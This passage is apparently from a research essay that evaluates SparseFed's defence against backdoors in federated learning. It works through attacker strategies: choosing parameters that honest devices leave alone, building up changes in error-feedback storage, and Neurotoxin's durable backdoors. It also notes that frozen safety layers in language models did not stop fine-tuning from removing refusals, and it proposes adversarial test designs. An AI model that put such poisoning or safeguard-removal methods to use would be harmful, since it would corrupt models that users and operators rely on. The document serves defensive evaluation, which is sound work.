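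Knowing the restriction therefore lets the attacker avoid a delay, but doesn't make its push any stronger. An attacker who uses this knowledge to avoid the delay also targets the parameters that honest devices change most, where those devices are most likely to undo the damage. With the same information, an attacker could instead choose parameters that honest devices leave alone and accept the delay. The test excluded this option, because its attackers discarded everything outside the top k.

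A small k does little by itself to stop an attacker either. In a linear model, even 1,000 free parameters could satisfy about twice as many conditions as there were images for the CIFAR-10 attackers to mislabel. SparseFed can also select different parameters every round.

### How high is the barrier?

We can calculate how hard it is for attackers to get changes applied immediately, at least in the first round, when the server has nothing stored. Let a be the length of the attackers' contribution to the average and ℓ the length of the honest contribution. If the attackers spread their contribution evenly over j parameters that honest devices don't change, each of those parameters receives a/√j.

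The squares of the honest entries add up to ℓ², so at most jℓ²/a² of them can be as large as the attackers' entries. All j malicious entries are therefore certain to enter the top k if

j ≤ k · a² / (a² + ℓ²)

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a typical round had two attackers and 98 honest devices, with a clipping limit of 5, so a is at most 0.1. If the honest devices all send the same update at the maximum length, ℓ is 4.9. If their updates are just as long but point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and ℓ is about 0.49.

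| k | Places guaranteed to attackers, honest devices agree | Places guaranteed to attackers, honest updates unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 39 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 196 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 1,960 |

These are minimums, so attackers could get more places if honest updates were shorter or more concentrated. The barrier is lowest at k = 50,000, the setting with the best ordinary accuracy. The barrier also depends on how much honest devices agree, which a defender can't control.

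The number of attackers matters even more. In Fang and Chen's test, four of the 20 devices were malicious and k was 10,000. If all the devices took part in each round and used the same clipping limit, then by the formula the attackers would be sure of 588 places when the honest devices' updates agree and 5,000 when those updates are unrelated. This may help explain why Fang and Chen's backdoor worked.

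A place in the top k doesn't guarantee a working backdoor, because each change is small and honest devices may reverse it. In later rounds, stored updates and momentum also affect which entries are largest. But the calculation shows that how strong the barrier is depends on k, the share of attackers and the honest data.

### Attackers who return every round

An attacker whose change misses the top k can also wait. In the five-parameter example, the server applied the stored change in the fifth round. That was only a toy example, though, because the honest devices never sent updates that opposed the change to the fifth parameter.

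Suppose instead that each of the nine honest devices pushes the parameter back by 0.05. The stored entry then grows by 0.055 per round, and the server applies it in the ninth round. If each pushes back by 0.12, the honest devices outweigh the attacker, and the server never applies the attacker's change. Over many rounds, the attacker's success depends more on how strongly the honest devices push back than on whether the parameter is in the top k in any one round.

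The SparseFed experiments include error feedback, and in the main image tests the attackers were active throughout training. SparseFed still held attack accuracy to 4.6% on CIFAR-10, so attacking every round wasn't enough in that test. However, those attackers calculated a new update from the current model each time. They could raise a parameter in one round and lower it in another, so that the changes partly cancelled in storage. Panda and colleagues don't test an attack designed to build up in storage.

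Their proof doesn't rule out such an attack. Ignoring momentum, it limits the total amount stored to half of γ, the loss from selection calculated earlier. For the CIFAR-10 network with a clipping limit of 5, this limit is about 12,800 if selection discards half of the ℓ1 norm. Two attackers among 100 devices can add at most about 256 per round, so the limit is large enough to hold 50 rounds of their largest possible contributions. Most of the stored amount would presumably come from honest updates, but the formula doesn't limit the attackers' share.

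The BackFed benchmark also suggests that one-round tests can flatter a defence, since clipping stopped a one-round attack but not a repeated one.

### Neurotoxin avoids the busiest parameters

Most backdoors in federated models fade once the attackers leave, because honest training overwrites them. Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to make backdoors last longer. The attackers estimate which parameters honest devices will change most, and keep the backdoor out of those. They can make this estimate from the model's latest change, without seeing anyone else's update.

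Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds from the end of the attack until attack accuracy falls below 50%. All their tests used norm clipping. In the main test, a model learned to predict the next word in Reddit comments, and one of the ten devices in each of 80 rounds was malicious. The table shows lifespans for three sets of trigger phrases.

| Share of parameters avoided | First set | Second set | Third set |
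|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

All three backdoors lasted longer when the attackers avoided the 1% or 5% of parameters that were updated most. When they avoided 15%, two of the three backdoors didn't last as long, probably because the attackers had given up too many useful parameters. Neurotoxin therefore works best when it avoids only a small share of the model's parameters.

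The attack also worked on images. A backdoor that made the model mislabel ordinary photographs lasted 279 rounds on CIFAR-10, compared with 116 for the basic attack, and 1,723 rounds on CIFAR-100, compared with 943. In a larger Reddit test with 100 devices per round, 150 malicious updates out of 300,000 were enough to create a backdoor that lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the basic attack.

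Neurotoxin's advantage was much smaller where backdoors were already easy to plant. On GPT-2, a larger language model, even the basic backdoor was hard to erase, so Neurotoxin added little. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it couldn't be expected to help against a defence that prevented the basic attack from working for even one round.

"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" offers a second explanation for why Neurotoxin backdoors last longer, based on how sharply a backdoor's loss rises when the model's parameters move. On CIFAR-10, the paper's measure of the steepest curvature fell from 899 with the basic attack to 210 with Neurotoxin. A change of the same size would therefore usually do less damage to the Neurotoxin backdoor, even if it reached the parameters the backdoor depends on.

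Random noise was more effective against Neurotoxin than against the basic attack. When the server added a small amount of noise to every parameter, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor on one set of Reddit triggers fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the basic attack's fell from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise has a bigger effect on a backdoor in rarely changed parameters because such a backdoor normally meets little disturbance.

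Sparse updates could also preserve an existing backdoor, because they leave most parameters unchanged. In the five-parameter example, suppose the attacker has changed the fifth parameter and left, and honest updates now push it back by an average of 0.01 per round. With plain averaging, the repair starts immediately. With top-k selection, it starts only after 46 rounds, when the stored correction exceeds the 0.45 on the second parameter.

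In the SparseFed paper's Reddit test, by contrast, honest training erased the backdoor faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone. But the attackers in that test did not try to avoid the parameters that honest training changes most, so honest updates may have greatly altered the parameters that held the backdoor.

### Neurotoxin against SparseFed

SparseFed should defend well against Neurotoxin, because it applies only the largest changes and an attacker using Neurotoxin avoids the parameters where they expect those changes. If the largest changes fell on the same parameters every round and the server discarded the rest, the attacker's changes would never reach the model.

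Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin against SparseFed on Reddit data. They describe SparseFed as "almost designed specifically to counter Neurotoxin", and it did weaken the attack. But it didn't stop the attack entirely, and the Neurotoxin backdoor still outlasted the basic one. They report this as a graph for a single task, so it's weak evidence about how large the remaining risk would be elsewhere.

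Error feedback is one likely reason the attack still worked, because malicious changes to quiet parameters can build up in storage.

Neurotoxin's estimate may also be less accurate under SparseFed. After the server changes a parameter, it clears that parameter's stored value, while the stored values of parameters it didn't select keep growing. Parameters that changed in one round may therefore be less likely to change in the next. An attacker who avoids them could accidentally use parameters that the server is about to select. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation. They could have distinguished between them by switching off error feedback and giving the attackers the true list of honest changes.

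Ashwinee Panda is the first author of the SparseFed paper and a joint first author of the Neurotoxin paper. He had a reason to want each method to look good, but he also knew SparseFed well enough to configure it properly, so its partial failure against Neurotoxin is less likely to be due to poor implementation. The failure also counts against the idea of a fundamental barrier, since Neurotoxin needed less information than the attack with known parameters.

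### Can a backdoor move to other parameters?

Neurotoxin shows that a backdoor doesn't need the parameters that honest training uses most. Even when attackers avoided the 45% used most, the backdoor lasted several rounds after the attack ended for two of the three sets of triggers. The backdoor was fragile, but an attacker who stayed active might not need it to last.

Other backdoors have depended on a small part of the network, such as a single filter in one Lockdown model or the last layers in the FL-PLAS digit experiment. A defender might conclude that protecting such backdoor-critical layers would stop backdoor attacks.

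But those results come from attackers who could change the whole model, so they don't show that the backdoor had to form where it did. Similarly, in language models, freezing the weights that produced refusals didn't stop fine-tuning from removing the refusals. To find out whether a layer is necessary for a backdoor, a researcher would have to freeze it, tell the attackers it is frozen, and let them train again.

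Polly's experiments with trusted adapters come closer to this, because his attackers knew the directions in which the model could move. The attacks mostly failed on one task and mostly succeeded on the other, so a defender who tested only the first task would have greatly overestimated the protection.

The tests of frozen safety layers and weights are weaker in this respect. Wei and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and the WSR-Tune paper all used ready-made training data, whereas a malicious customer who knew which layers were frozen could choose examples with that in mind. The published rates of unsafe answers therefore come from tests that didn't try to get around the defence, and a determined attacker might achieve higher rates.

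### How to design a convincing test

The defenders should first fix the settings they would use in practice and publish the code. For SparseFed, these settings include k, the clipping limit, the learning-rate schedule and the treatment of momentum. The defenders should state in advance what would count as success, such as a maximum attack accuracy and a maximum loss of ordinary accuracy at the same value of k. A separate team, with a reason to want the defence to fail, should then design the attacks.

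To show that the restriction itself is responsible for any protection, they would need to compare SparseFed with several similar systems:

- clipping alone, with momentum weakened by about the same amount as in SparseFed
- a server that changes k randomly chosen parameters each round
- top-k selection without error feedback.

If choosing the trainable parameters at random protected the model just as well, the theory about where honest updates fall would explain little of the protection. If attacks succeeded only with error feedback, which stores the discarded part of each update and adds it to later ones, the problem would be that storage, although removing it would probably also slow honest training.

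The attacks should cover different goals, because honest data counteracts some attacks more than others. At a minimum, attackers should try to make the model mislabel ordinary images, plant a trigger that no honest device has seen, and change the model's answers on rare but genuine inputs. For each goal, the team should start with attackers who know only the rule, then also give them the model's past changes, the honest updates and finally the server's stored values.

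The team could test the effect of timing separately by giving every attack the same number of malicious updates and arranging them as a short burst, as a longer campaign, or evenly across the run. Honest training should continue after the attackers leave. A few hundred rounds might not be enough, since one of the Neurotoxin backdoors lasted 1,723 rounds.

An attack's failure is informative only if the attack can beat a weaker defence, so each attack should first succeed against clipping alone or against SparseFed without clipping. An attacker with extra knowledge should never do worse than one without it, because the attacker could ignore that knowledge. If the attacker does do worse, the team hasn't finished designing the attack. The team should also raise the share of malicious devices until the attack succeeds, and report that share. If the attack still fails when half the devices are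 malicious, it is probably broken.

The headline result should be the most successful attack. An average over ten attacks could look good even if one of them always worked, and a real attacker would choose that one. The number of runs matters too. If an attack fails in all n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success in a new run is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 63% after three failures and about 10% after thirty.

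A test of frozen layers in a language model could follow the same plan. The attackers would receive the list of frozen weights and choose their own training examples, and the provider would apply its usual data filter before training. The testers would then measure unsafe answers and performance on the customer's task, with and without those weights frozen.

Panda and colleagues say that their SparseFed experiments can be reproduced within a few hours on a single graphics processor, so a small research group could run each serious attack on SparseFed thirty times.
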